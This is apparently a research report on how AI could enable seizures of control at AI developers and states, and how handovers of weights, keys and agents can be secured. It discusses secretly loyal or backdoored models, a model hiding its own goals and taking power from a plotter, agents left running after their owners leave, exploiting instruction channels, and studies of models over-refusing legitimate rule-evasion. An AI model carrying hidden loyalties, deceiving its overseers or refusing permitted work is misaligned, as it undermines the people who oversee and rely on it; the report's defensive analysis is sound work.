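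A new chief executive should have an advantage over most outside auditors, because they have an obvious suspect in the previous leader and access to the company's own records. This advantage disappears if the previous leader could delete or alter the records before leaving. Forethought recommends giving auditors the training data, the code and its full history of changes. For a handover, it may be even more important to keep a copy of these where no single executive can reach it.

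Banerjee and Aarne judged in *AI Integrity* (2026) that models did not yet have the awareness, intelligence or agency to scheme on somebody's behalf across many situations, but might soon develop them. They also considered all the main defenses underdeveloped, including security, audits of data and models, and monitoring of models in use. Models have improved quickly, so the first judgment may become outdated sooner than the second.

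### A deputy who can act before others notice

The remaining risk comes from someone having much better AI than everyone else. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects companies to restrict even their own employees' access to dangerous capabilities, and top executives to demand exemptions. If AI also replaces many of the companies' researchers, fewer people will have a reason to use the best models.

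This would help a deputy most in the interval, when time is short. Forethought estimates that an advanced AI system could do a month's thinking, or even a year's, in a day. The Friday-night company has 60 hours between the chief executive's stroke and nine on Monday morning. At those speeds, one copy of the model could do two and a half months to two and a half years of thinking in that time. The deputy could run many copies, while the other directors might still be trying to arrange a meeting.

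Singh found that people's expectations are decisive in coups, and the deputy could use the model to influence them. Forethought imagines officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the armed forces rely on and using it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. In a company, the deputy might not need to hack anything. If the directors, security staff and researchers all asked the company's own model what was happening, whoever controlled its answers could influence what they all expected about who would end up in charge. The directors could protect themselves by taking advice from human lawyers or from another developer's model.

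Davidson is less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough. In the AXRP interview, he said its most obvious use would be to get advice on placing loyal AI in important institutions. The risks also reinforce one another. A chief executive whose AI engineers openly obey every order could have them build a secret loyalty into the next model without any human employee knowing.

### Why patience stops paying

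In the earlier waiting calculation, a son with 40 years left expected 27 years on the throne if he waited and 24 if he tried to seize it, because a seizure had a 0.6 chance of success. If AI raises that chance to 0.95, he expects 0.95 × 40 = 38 years from seizing the throne and still 27 from waiting, so choosing a young heir no longer keeps the ruler safe.

The other protections also weaken. Even if the son were certain to remain heir, he would wait only if the ruler had less than two years left. With his usual 0.9 chance of remaining heir, he would seize the throne even if the ruler were due to leave in one year, because waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 39 = 35.1 years.

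Harsher punishment does little to deter plotters who rarely fail. The son with the less secure place, who expected 21 years from waiting, would originally have stayed loyal if the punishment for a failed coup were as bad for him as losing more than 7.5 years of rule. Now it would have to be as bad as losing more than 340 years. An heir also does little to protect the ruler from other challengers. A general who must defeat both the ruler and the heir would succeed with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, compared with 0.36 before.

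The 0.95 is an invented number for a case where the heir has better AI than the ruler. If the ruler had the better AI, the chance of a successful seizure might fall to 0.1. Seizing would then be worth only 4 years and the heir would wait, but the ruler might never have to leave. Both outcomes depend on how unequal their access to AI is. Two sides with equally good AI might be no more tempted to fight than they would be without it, though they could still disagree about who would win.

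### Rivals and suppliers

Competition between developers could keep access from becoming so unequal. If several companies have models of similar quality, a board, a court or a government can use one company's model against someone who has taken control of another's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that a convincing account must also explain why the available means of correction fail.

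Forethought expects fewer AI projects to compete, because training costs are rising and governments might merge the leading projects for security. Once AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous difference in capability. This last step in the forecast matters most, because if the lead doesn't grow, rivals have time to respond.

Davidson thinks that having even two independent developers would reduce the risk considerably. Each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties, and an army could let one company's AI control a robot while giving the other's the power to shut the robot down. But having rival developers protects a country better than it protects either developer's board. A competitor can't stop the deputy from taking over the Friday-night company, and might welcome the chaos there.

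A leader with an obedient AI workforce would still depend on other people. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that AI increases a state's capacity but makes the person in charge dependent on AI agents and their providers. In 2023, for example, OpenAI relied on Microsoft's data centers, and obedient agents would have needed them too. However, a few suppliers may be easier to win over or threaten than thousands of soldiers, and a ruler who owns the data centers depends on fewer suppliers.

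Rulers have long divided their armed forces so that no one commander could take over. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues that dividing computing resources offers similar protection only if no single coalition can block every route to recovery. Two data centers under the same administrator would not meet that condition.

### Staff who refuse

AI companies still need their researchers, and in 2026 some researchers used this leverage to oppose their employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that some have pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some researchers publicly criticized a political group that favors AI, and Brockman canceled a further $25 million donation to it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues still employed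 there endorsed his concerns.

The companies did not give way on everything. Curi also reports that OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The disputes were also about policy, which employees could see and discuss openly. Someone seizing control during a handover would try to give employees less time and information.

Davidson agrees that staff are a real obstacle at present. He said that if a company told its employees to keep a coup quiet, they would soon talk. But their influence depends on the company needing their work. Models already do a growing share of the work at Anthropic, so this influence may be declining, although scarce researchers can become more valuable for a while as AI takes over routine tasks.

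Forethought therefore recommends that employees keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them, with different human teams in charge of different stages. Davidson also encourages employees to decide in advance what would make them blow the whistle. He is wary of employees secretly altering a model to prevent a coup, because that is very similar to secretly altering it to enable one.

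Staff can also refuse to accept a lawful decision, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023. Whether or not they were right, a check that depends on employees' loyalties favors the leader they like, who may be the one trying to stay in power.

### An AI that keeps the power

A plotter who relies on AI has to trust it. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued to Davidson that if a company can build a model that hides its loyalty from everyone else, it should worry that the model is hiding other goals from the company too. He thought even a 5% chance of this should deter executives, who already have comfortable lives.

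Davidson replied that the company might have good evidence from its own tests that the model was loyal. He expects secret loyalties to become possible before models can deceive their developers unaided, because a large research effort can achieve much more than a model working out a deception on the spot. A company might also be willing to release a model despite a small risk of hidden goals, and adding a secret loyalty might not increase that risk much. But he conceded that a plotter would probably need to spread the model faster than planned, especially into the armed forces, and that anyone worried about hidden goals would hesitate to do that.

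The waiting calculation suggests that the objection deters only people who take the danger seriously. If the son thinks the AI has a 5% chance of keeping the throne for itself, seizing is still worth 0.95 × 38 = 36.1 years. He would prefer to wait only if that chance exceeded about 29%. A much smaller chance would deter an heir who also cared what happened to everyone else, but such an heir is less likely to attempt a coup.

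The country would also be in danger if the plotter misjudged the AI's loyalty. A president who wrongly believed that an automated army was loyal could still carry out a coup, and the AI might later take power from the president.

### How far away this is

Davidson told AXRP that models were still too unreliable for a company to be confident of getting away with a secret loyalty. Even a very capable model would have to extend its control to hundreds of military systems while contractors and officers looked for signs of tampering. He thought this might be impossible, which would make a coup by a company much less likely than one by a head of state, who can ask for obedience openly.

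Seizing a company is a smaller task than seizing a country, and it requires no robots. The deputy in the Friday-night example might only need to win over a few directors and keep the system running. AI could help with much of that well before it could help anyone take over a country. But the deputy would still face courts and police, so a 0.95 chance of keeping control is hard to believe today. That figure would be more plausible if the company became powerful enough to resist the state, or if officials backed the deputy.

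Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives the period as the next 30 years. He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some influence. He was less sure that a leader would do something as extreme as making the AI secretly loyal to them, or that the plan would work.

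He illustrated this with two uncertain steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and said the total might need to be higher because either a company or a president could attempt a coup. At 20% per step the result would be 4%, and at 60% it would be 36%. These are personal judgments, with no record of similar events to check them against. They also cover coups at any time, so they don't show how much of the risk arises during a handover.

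## Handing over model weights, keys and computing power

A new chief executive of the Friday-night company might still have to get the passwords from the deputy. Transferring custody is a practical procedure, and security engineers have decades of experience with similar ones, though mostly for things that are easier to control than an AI model.

### The steps of a handover

The company first needs a list of everything it is handing over, including every stored copy of the weights, backups and unfinished versions from training among them, as well as encryption keys, administrator accounts, data-center contracts and running AI agents. Someone has to keep the list up to date before anybody leaves, because a departing chief executive may be the only person who remembers a copy made for a partner two years earlier. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*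 reported OpenAI's statement in October 2023 that it shared its unreleased weights with no outside company except Microsoft. A complete list would therefore probably have had to cover both companies when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman a month later.

The security staff then have to verify the new holder's identity and confirm that the board made the appointment. A usurper can fake an email or a voice, so the staff should call the directors themselves, on numbers recorded in advance. The company's charter determines who has the legal right to direct the staff.

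Next, the staff grant the new holder access and test it. One good test is to restore a backup of the model and compute its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. If the fingerprint matches the one on record, the new holder has the current, unaltered model.

Changing a password doesn't fully revoke the old holder's access. Open sessions and credentials that the old holder issued to software may keep working, and a private phone number may still be able to reset an account. Staff deal with these first, then search for leftover copies and agents. They record each step in a log that neither the old holder nor the new one can edit.

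If the company rents its data centers, the provider also has to recognize the new holder, so the contract should name the people who can change the administrators. Computing power is in one way the easiest part of the system to hand over, because a machine can't be in two places and the company can check that it controls each one.

### Granting and revoking in the right order

If staff revoke the old access first and the new credentials then fail, nobody can repair a security hole or release an urgent fix. If they grant the new access first, two people can give valid commands for a while. The departing holder could use that time to copy the weights or lock out the successor.

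To limit the risk in a planned handover, the staff can prepare the new credentials in advance, test them on something harmless, and then activate them at the same moment they cancel the old ones. In a dismissal for misconduct, the old leader's keys are usually a bigger risk than a short gap in access, so the staff should revoke them before activating the new ones. The gap is tolerable if the people on duty can still shut systems down.

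### Copies that stay behind

A handover of model weights is harder to verify than a change of office because the departing holder can keep a copy. The new holder can prove that they have a working copy and that staff deleted the listed copies, but nobody can prove that no other copies exist.

The company can make secret copying harder by limiting outgoing traffic from the servers that store the weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the limit is one megabyte per second, copying them over the network would take about 23 days, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing. The limit wouldn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the data center, and it wouldn't affect copies made before it existed.

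A former chief executive who still had a copy of the weights couldn't run the model for millions of users without data centers, and the model would fall behind as newer ones came out. But running a few copies could be enough to carry out a cyberattack or found a competitor.

Knowledge is even harder to recover. A RAND report on protecting research insights notes that a company can keep weights in one place and secure them, while design know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

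### Agents left running

An AI agent may keep working after the person who started it is gone. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explores this through design fiction, in the form of an invented technical standard from 2035. In this fiction, agents run on a blockchain, a record kept by thousands of independent computers, and pay for their own computing. When an owner dies or loses the keys, the agents keep trading because nothing in the system registers the death. The paper also describes a real project, Spore.fun, launched in 2024, whose agents have their own wallets and raise money to keep running.

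A company can stop its own agents more easily because they run on its accounts, but only if somebody knows about them. The stricken chief executive of the Friday-night company might have had an agent that sent weekly research summaries to a private address, or one that approved requests for computing time. Canceling the chief executive's password may not stop these agents if they have their own credentials.

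One remedy is to make every agent's permissions expire after, say, seven days unless a current employee renews them. An agent that nobody remembers would then stop by itself. But an agent that repairs security holes could also stop during a crisis, so the company would need a short list of exempt agents, with at least two people responsible for each.

### Requiring several keyholders

Nobody has to trust one person with the most dangerous powers if using them takes several people. Suppose five people have keys, and each is available when needed with probability 0.9 and corrupt with probability 0.05, independently of the others. If any three can act together, the chance that enough of them are available is

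10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the chance of capture, meaning that enough holders are corrupt to act on their own.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough holders are available | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.003% |
| 3, with two seats vacant | 72.9% | 0.01% |
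| 2, with two seats vacant | 97.2% | 0.7% |

Requiring signatures from three of five holders seems a good compromise for most purposes, but if two seats are empty, all three remaining holders must be available, which happens only 72.9% of the time. Lowering the requirement to two signatures restores most of the availability but makes capture about six times as likely as with five holders and three required signatures. Someone who wants to paralyze the company could create the vacancies on purpose, so the company needs trained substitutes who can fill a seat quickly.

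The assumption that the holders are independent fails in a contested handover, because they hear the same rumors and several may owe their jobs to the same person. If three of the five always act together, the company has a 90% chance of being able to act and a 5% chance of capture, the same as if it had given the key to one person.

Honest holders can also disagree about who is in charge. If they split three against two, a four-signature rule leaves the company unable to act. A two-signature rule is worse, because both groups can use the key. If the rule requires signatures from more than half of all the holders, two separate groups can never both have enough.

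Keyholders can share a secret without any of them knowing it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into pieces so that people can rebuild it by combining a chosen number of them. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. The company picks a random curve that has height 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*², and gives the five people its heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three people can work out that it starts at 7. Two people can't, because curves with many different starting heights pass through their two points. Real systems use huge numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which two people learn nothing about the key from their pieces.

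Once the holders rebuild a key, whoever controls the computer they used can copy it. A safer design keeps the key inside a tamper-resistant device that works only when enough people unlock it. Weights are too large for such a device, but the key that encrypts stored weights fits. This protects backups better than the running model, because data-center machines normally need unencrypted weights to run it.

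### The internet's root key

Since 2010, a system of this kind has protected the internet's Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. Digital signatures let computers check that a DNS answer is genuine, and the chain of signatures ends at a single root key. ICANN, the non-profit that took over stewardship of internet naming from the US government, is responsible for the key, and its affiliate IANA manages it.

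Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the private part of the key stays in tamper-resistant devices at guarded sites. Activating a device requires three of seven officers, all from outside IANA, ICANN and Verisign, the company that signs the day-to-day records. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups requires five of seven outsiders who each hold a piece of it and must prove every year that they still have it. The key can't be rebuilt if three pieces are lost, and the annual check gives IANA time to replace missing pieces before that happens.

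With the same invented probabilities as before, at least three of the seven officers would be available 99.98% of the time, and the chance that at least three are corrupt would be 0.38%. For five officers, the figures are 97.4% and 0.0006%. Requiring five suits an emergency power that people rarely need but could badly misuse.

The officers usually meet four times a year, at a site in California or one in Virginia, to sign the next three months of records in a public ceremony. In February 2020, the lock on a safe failed the day before a ceremony. Kim Davies, who runs IANA's operations, writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that workers needed about 20 hours over two days to drill it open. The ceremony took place four days late, and IANA (2020) recalled worrying whether it could finish the work before the officers had to fly home.

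The pandemic then simultaneously prevented officers around the world from traveling, a shared shock that is not accounted for in the 99.98% figure. ICANN had spread them around the world to reduce other risks. IANA considered using the officers' credentials without them. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list in March 2020 that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. In April, four officers handed their credentials to IANA staff and took part remotely. This gave the staff enough credentials to activate the key by themselves for that ceremony. They signed nine months of records instead of three so that they wouldn't have to repeat the arrangement soon.

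IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) even lets staff drill open the officers' deposit boxes, on film and with signed statements, if the officers can't attend and there is no time to wait. The three-officer rule therefore can't physically stop a determined operator, but it makes secret use of the key very difficult. That may be the most an AI company can expect from its own keyholders if its staff control the building.

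### Replacing the root key

ICANN also has to replace the key itself from time to time, without leaving a gap in signing or having two keys sign at once. It publishes the new key while still signing with the old one, so that resolvers, the computers that look up names, can add it to the keys they trust. ICANN then starts signing with the new key instead, and keeps the old one on the published list for a few months before revoking it.

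| Step | First replacement | Second replacement |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN generates the new key | October 2016 | April 2024 |
| Publishes it beside the old one | July 2017 | January 2025 |
| Starts signing with it | October 11, 2018 | October 11, 2026 |
| Revokes the old key | January 2019 | Planned for January 11, 2027 |
| Deletes the old key from its devices | May and August 2019 | Planned to start in April 2027 |

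ICANN planned the first switch for October 2017 but postponed it two weeks beforehand, and it happened a year late. About 4% of the roughly 12,000 resolvers that reported their settings that September had only the old key and would have stopped working for their users, according to APNIC's *Update on the Root KSK Rollover Project* (2017). A later presentation to the Finnish network operators' group NOG.fi attributed the delay to noisy measurements, so the warning may have overstated the danger. *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* (Müller, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found no major problems for end users when the switch happened, but identified many ways to improve the process.

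The second replacement was about five years late. ICANN had been preparing it for 2021 when the pandemic delayed it. ICANN later abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the devices holding it were nearing the end of their life. By July 2026, more than 95% of reporting resolvers recognized the new key, according to ICANN.

The switch went ahead on October 11, 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had finished as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, but found an administrator whose older mail servers had stopped delivering messages and a router owner whose device had only the old key. Some systems had evidently missed the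 change despite a 21-month overlap.

An AI company can copy parts of this procedure. Before canceling an old credential, it can measure how many of its systems accept the new one and postpone the switch if too many don't. It can also rehearse transfers of custody, because its first real one may come during a crisis. The people who look after the root key had held more than 30 ceremonies before they first replaced it.

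The most important difference between signing keys and model weights is that weights can't be revoked. A signing key is useful only while other people's computers trust it, so ICANN can make an old copy worthless by revoking the key, but weights work for anyone who can run them. IANA's policy treats a new key as compromised, and forbids its use, if anyone loses track of a copy in transit. An AI company that followed this rule would have to abandon a model whenever it couldn't account for a disk containing the weights.

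### Protecting weights from senior insiders

The best-known security standard for weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND, which sets out five levels of security. In a piece with the same title, the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct methods of attack in it and describes attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state operations. RAND's newsletter lists some measures companies can take immediately, including giving fewer people access to the weights, watching for insider threats and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

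Giving fewer people access to the model weights reduces the risk of theft, but requiring them to act together reduces it much more. If 20 people can each copy the weights alone, and each independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 64%. With three people, it is 14%. If copying the weights requires two of those three to agree, the chance that corrupt people can copy them falls to 0.7%.

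Any such system is harder to enforce against a chief executive than against an ordinary thief, because a chief executive can order somebody to change the rules, perhaps with a plausible reason such as an urgent product launch. OpenAI's October 2023 statement mentioned investment in "insider threat safeguards" but did not specify whether these applied to its own executives. Forethought recommends security that holds against executives, and also that AI systems used for research refuse to help anyone get around the safeguards. Such refusals will matter more as companies let AI agents administer their systems, because an agent with an administrator's password has an insider's access.

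Protecting the weights from a chief executive probably requires that no executive account can reach them directly and that people from separate parts of the company approve any change to the access rules. Alerts about unusual access should go to independent directors as well as to management. These safeguards are inferred from how IANA divides its powers, and they slow down legitimate work. Engineers who need a second signature for every repair will look for shortcuts, which will replace the official rules if everyone uses them.

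If signatures from three of five keyholders are enough, the chief executive could still gain control by replacing three of them with allies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that IANA normally replaces its outside representatives only one or two at a time, and its *Trusted Community Representatives* publicly lists a dozen backups. If a company allowed one replacement every three months, a chief executive would need at least six months to install three allies, and the first two appointments might make the directors suspicious before the third. The same limit would slow a new chief executive who had good reason to distrust the keyholders left by the last one.

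## Whose instructions an AI system follows when authority is disputed

Even a deputy with every password at the Friday-night company would need the model to cooperate. Whether it did would depend on how its developers had trained it. Developers have published rules about whom their models should obey, but mainly for everyday conflicts, such as a customer asking for something that a business has forbidden. Those conflicts are much easier to resolve than a fight over who runs the developer.

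### From written rules to trained behavior

Engineers turn a model specification into training material. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to write conversations in which the constitution is relevant, write responses that fit it, and rank possible responses. Anthropic can then train later models on this material, which makes them more likely to respond in the preferred way.

A trained model's behavior never matches its written specification exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons. Training may lag behind the latest version of the specification, or accidentally teach something that contradicts it. Training also can't cover every situation. Finally, a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. The last two problems seem the most serious for a succession crisis, which is rare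 and unlike the conversations that make up most training data.

Anthropic wrote its published constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialized models don't fully fit it. So an executive fighting for control of a developer might have access to a model trained on rules that differ from the published ones.

### Two specifications compared

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The comparison here uses the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI revised the spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the order of authority, but both revisions included small edits that the notes don't describe.

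| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Who ranks above whom | Anthropic, then the businesses that build on Claude, then users, though not as a strict ranking | Fixed "root" rules, then OpenAI's system messages, then developers who build on the model, then users |
| Person or process | Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say on safety | Authority depends on the channel a message comes through; root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies |
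| Bypassed process or stolen weights | On strong evidence, Claude should stop helping and become passive, without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown | The rules on authority cover neither case; if two root rules conflict, the model should "default to inaction" |
| Illegitimate power | Claude must never help anyone seize extreme, illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks | Models must not help with targeted political manipulation; OpenAI also promises not to allow uses that erode "participation in civic processes" |

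In OpenAI's scheme, software outside the model labels each message as coming from OpenAI, a developer or a user. If the chief executive typed an order into an ordinary chat window, it would have only a user's authority. But anyone who controlled the labeling software could send orders as OpenAI. When two messages of the same rank conflict, the model follows the later one. That makes sense for a user who changes their mind, but if two rival boards could both send system messages, each could cancel the other's orders by sending new ones.

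Root rules are harder to change, because OpenAI wants each model to follow the version of the Model Spec it was trained on and ignore later ones. OpenAI says that a broad group from different departments approves final changes to the spec. This should slow down a single executive, but a new chief executive might be able to end the practice because it is internal.

Anthropic's reliance on official processes works better against a lone usurper, because Claude doesn't have to obey an executive who bypasses those processes. It doesn't help much when two boards both claim to be the official process. Nor does it stop someone who has the weights, computers and skilled engineers from retraining the model. Claude is not supposed to resist retraining even after a theft, so becoming passive would delay a thief only until the retraining was done.

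Anthropic accepts this weakness and puts human oversight above even the model's ethics because current models can have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. A model that resisted retraining whenever it judged its overseers illegitimate would be dangerous if it judged wrongly.

The constitution asks Claude to make some judgments about legitimacy, including whether people are gaining power by fair means and remain subject to courts and elections. The absolute ban covers only extreme cases, so a struggle for control of one company would usually fall under the more general guidance, where the answer is less predictable.

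A critique in Lawfare objects that calling Anthropic's document a constitution borrows the authority of public law for a corporate product, while Anthropic keeps ultimate authority over the model. This matters for succession because Anthropic's leaders can revise the document, whereas a real constitution is usually hard for the current government to change alone. The document therefore restrains a future leader only if others at the company can stop that leader from changing it.

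### Two boards and one model

In a hypothetical dispute, a founder claims to hold most of the votes in an AI company and signs a resolution replacing the board with new directors. The old board replies that the founder's extra votes lapsed last year and passes a resolution dismissing the new directors. A court will rule in ten days.

The head of infrastructure sides with the new board, so that board controls the software that sends instructions to the model. The model is serving customers, repairing security holes and helping to build its successor. Each board orders it to lock the other out.

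| Rule for the model | Who gains before the ruling | How a rival could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the last recognized holder | The old board | Contest a lawful dismissal in order to stay in charge |
| Obey whoever has custody | The new board | Take the passwords first, as a thief also could |
| Follow the law | Neither board, unless a court issues an early order | Forge a court order or look for a friendly judge |
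| Carry on with routine work only | Mostly the new board, which appears to be running the company | Break a seizure into small requests that seem routine |
| Stop | Competitors, and anyone who wants the company to fail | Start a dispute, or threaten to, in order to shut the company down |

If an AI system obeys the last recognized holder of authority during a dispute, this avoids a race for the passwords. But a dismissed board could then gain ten more days in power by contesting its dismissal, even if it had only a 10% chance of winning in court. The rule is much safer when combined with a freeze on irreversible acts.

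If developers make no special provision, a model will roughly obey whoever has custody of it, because it takes instructions from whoever controls its official channel. The model doesn't have to judge anything, and there is rarely doubt about whom it will obey. However, anyone who expects a dispute has a reason to seize the passwords early, much as Ottoman princes had to prepare for the race to the capital.

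The law doesn't immediately settle which board the model should obey, since both have an arguable case. Some actions are still illegal whichever board is right. For example, neither board may destroy records that the court needs or forge the other directors' signatures.

While the old and new boards dispute control, limiting the model to routine work lets the company keep serving customers and fixing security holes. But it is hard to decide which tasks are routine. Engineers reset passwords, add administrators and copy backups every week, and the new board could combine these tasks to shut the old board out within days. The company would need to write a list of permitted tasks in advance and leave off anything that changes who has access. Even then, staff and customers could come to expect the new board to win because it would look like the one in charge.

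Stopping altogether could do the most damage, even though it seems neutral. Customers would lose the service, and attackers could exploit security holes that nobody was fixing. Copies that obeyed the rule would also do nothing to hinder a rival's copy that ignored it.

Combining rules would work better than using any of the five alone. Until the court rules, the model would do only the listed routine work and refuse orders from either board to change access, retrain it or release a new version. After the ruling, it would obey the board the court recognized. Judges already impose similar limits on people. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the court that decides who a company's directors are can order both sides to stick to ordinary business until it rules.

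Someone still has to tell the model that there is a dispute. In this example, the new board controls the channel for that message and would prefer that the model carry on as if there were no dispute.

### Following the law instead of the leader

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design AI agents to obey human laws. They are concerned with agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and so could do many things that would be crimes if a person did them. Under their proposal, such an agent would refuse an illegal order even if obeying it would benefit the person who gave it.

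The law of agency governs people who act on someone else's behalf. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that this body of law assumes human agents must obey the law themselves and answer for their own violations. Otherwise an employer could profit from crimes by having somebody else commit them. Nobody can imprison an AI agent, so a leader who replaced employees with AI would no longer face this check unless developers built it into the AI.

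The stakes are higher for governments than for companies. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that officials should verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government power. Vice President Pence's refusal in 2021 to go beyond what he thought the law allowed shows how much such obedience to the law can matter in a disputed succession.

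The law may also be a more legitimate source of rules than a company's own specification. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that companies write their specifications with little public input, while laws in a democracy ideally come from open and accountable processes. They describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", to which developers can add other requirements.

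OpenAI's Model Spec includes a general rule about obeying the law, but places it below the root rules, at a level that OpenAI can override through system messages. Some narrower bans on helping with illegal acts are root rules. The general rule is therefore weakest against the people who control OpenAI's system messages, who are also the people most likely to matter in a fight over the company.

#### When the law is silent or has just changed

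An AI system that follows the law can't restrain a ruler who has already rewritten the law. If an AI system had been required to follow the law when Guinea's army abolished the constitution in 1984, it would have had to treat either the old constitution or the army's decrees as the law.

One reply is that changing the law usually takes time and the cooperation of many people, which gives opponents a chance to respond. Developers could also tie a model to the law as it stood on a fixed date, but the model would then disregard a legitimate parliament's new laws, perhaps including laws to restrain its developer. The objection still seems serious for countries, but it is weaker for companies, because a rival board can't rewrite corporate law in ten days.

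Gaps in the law are more of a problem in a company. Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI systems could use methods of legal interpretation when no rule clearly applies. But in the two-boards case, the lawyers disagree about how to interpret the rules. A model that picked the better argument would be deciding the dispute in place of a judge, without hearing both sides.

A model's developer, servers and users may be in different countries with different laws. This causes less difficulty in disputes over who runs a company, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where the company is incorporated. The problem would be much harder if two governments gave the model's operators conflicting orders. Some laws also depend on a person's intent, and it isn't clear how to apply them to an AI system.

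#### What a model can check

A model can't phone the directors to check who has authority. It has only the messages and documents that people or software give it, and a usurper can forge these or withhold some.

False alarms would be common if models tried to detect takeovers from conversations alone. Suppose users send a model 10,000 false stories a month about a takeover of its developer, as jokes or tricks, while a real takeover happens once in ten years. If the model treated 1% of the stories as true, it would wrongly stop helping 100 times a month, or 12,000 times for every real takeover.

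The company could instead announce a dispute through a separate signal that several keyholders or a judge must sign, so the model would not have to infer whether there is a dispute. But the model would rely on other software to check the signatures, and whoever controlled the data center could alter that software or block the signal. This would work best if the data center's owner or another outside body could also see the signal and act on it.

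#### Who gave the model the right to judge?

If a model does most of a company's work, its refusal to work for one side could decide who wins a dispute over control. OpenAI's employees had this kind of influence in 2023, but they were hundreds of people who could disagree with one another. Copies of one model would mostly respond in the same way, and whoever trained them would have shaped that response.

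OpenAI uses a chain of command for a related reason. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for everyone. Its Model Spec also bars models from enforcing laws or morality, for instance by reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative.

Supporters of law-following AI can reply that refusing to take part gives a model less power than intervening would, just as a soldier who won't fire on a crowd has not taken command of the army. Following a court's decision also requires less judgment than deciding which leader deserves to win. This is a good reply when the conditions for refusal are few, public and set in advance. It is less convincing when the model has to interpret a vague word such as "illegitimate", because small differences in training could then change the outcome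 of a succession.

### How well models follow these rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec. Another model graded the responses using rubrics that researchers had checked. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the conversations by importance. The conversations were also simple, everyday ones, with no agents or deliberate attempts to trick the model. A contested handover would probably involve both.

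In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at requests for help with gaining power. They sent 24 American and Chinese models such requests, set in workplaces, governments, families and elsewhere. They counted a response as a refusal only if it gave no significant help.

| What the user asked for | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
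| To make someone else lose power, without gaining any | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

A deputy who asked one of these models for help displacing a chief executive would therefore usually have received some. That isn't necessarily a failure, because people compete for jobs and none of the requests mentioned illegal or harmful methods. The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%.

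The figures may not carry over to real use. Each model got only one message and had its reasoning turned off. In an early check on eight models, refusals were less common with reasoning on, and a persistent user might get even more help. But the models would probably resist more if a request openly involved forgery or theft. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent. A rival who used AI agents to scheme might therefore get less help from other models, unless the agents posed as people.

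Refusing too much can also help a usurper. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether 18 model configurations would help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd, open to justified exceptions or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after discussing the reason the rule didn't deserve obedience. A usurper might therefore get a model's help taking power, and then benefit when models refuse to help people evade the new rules. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different models and requests. But it suggests that a general tendency to respect rules won't protect a legitimate leader.

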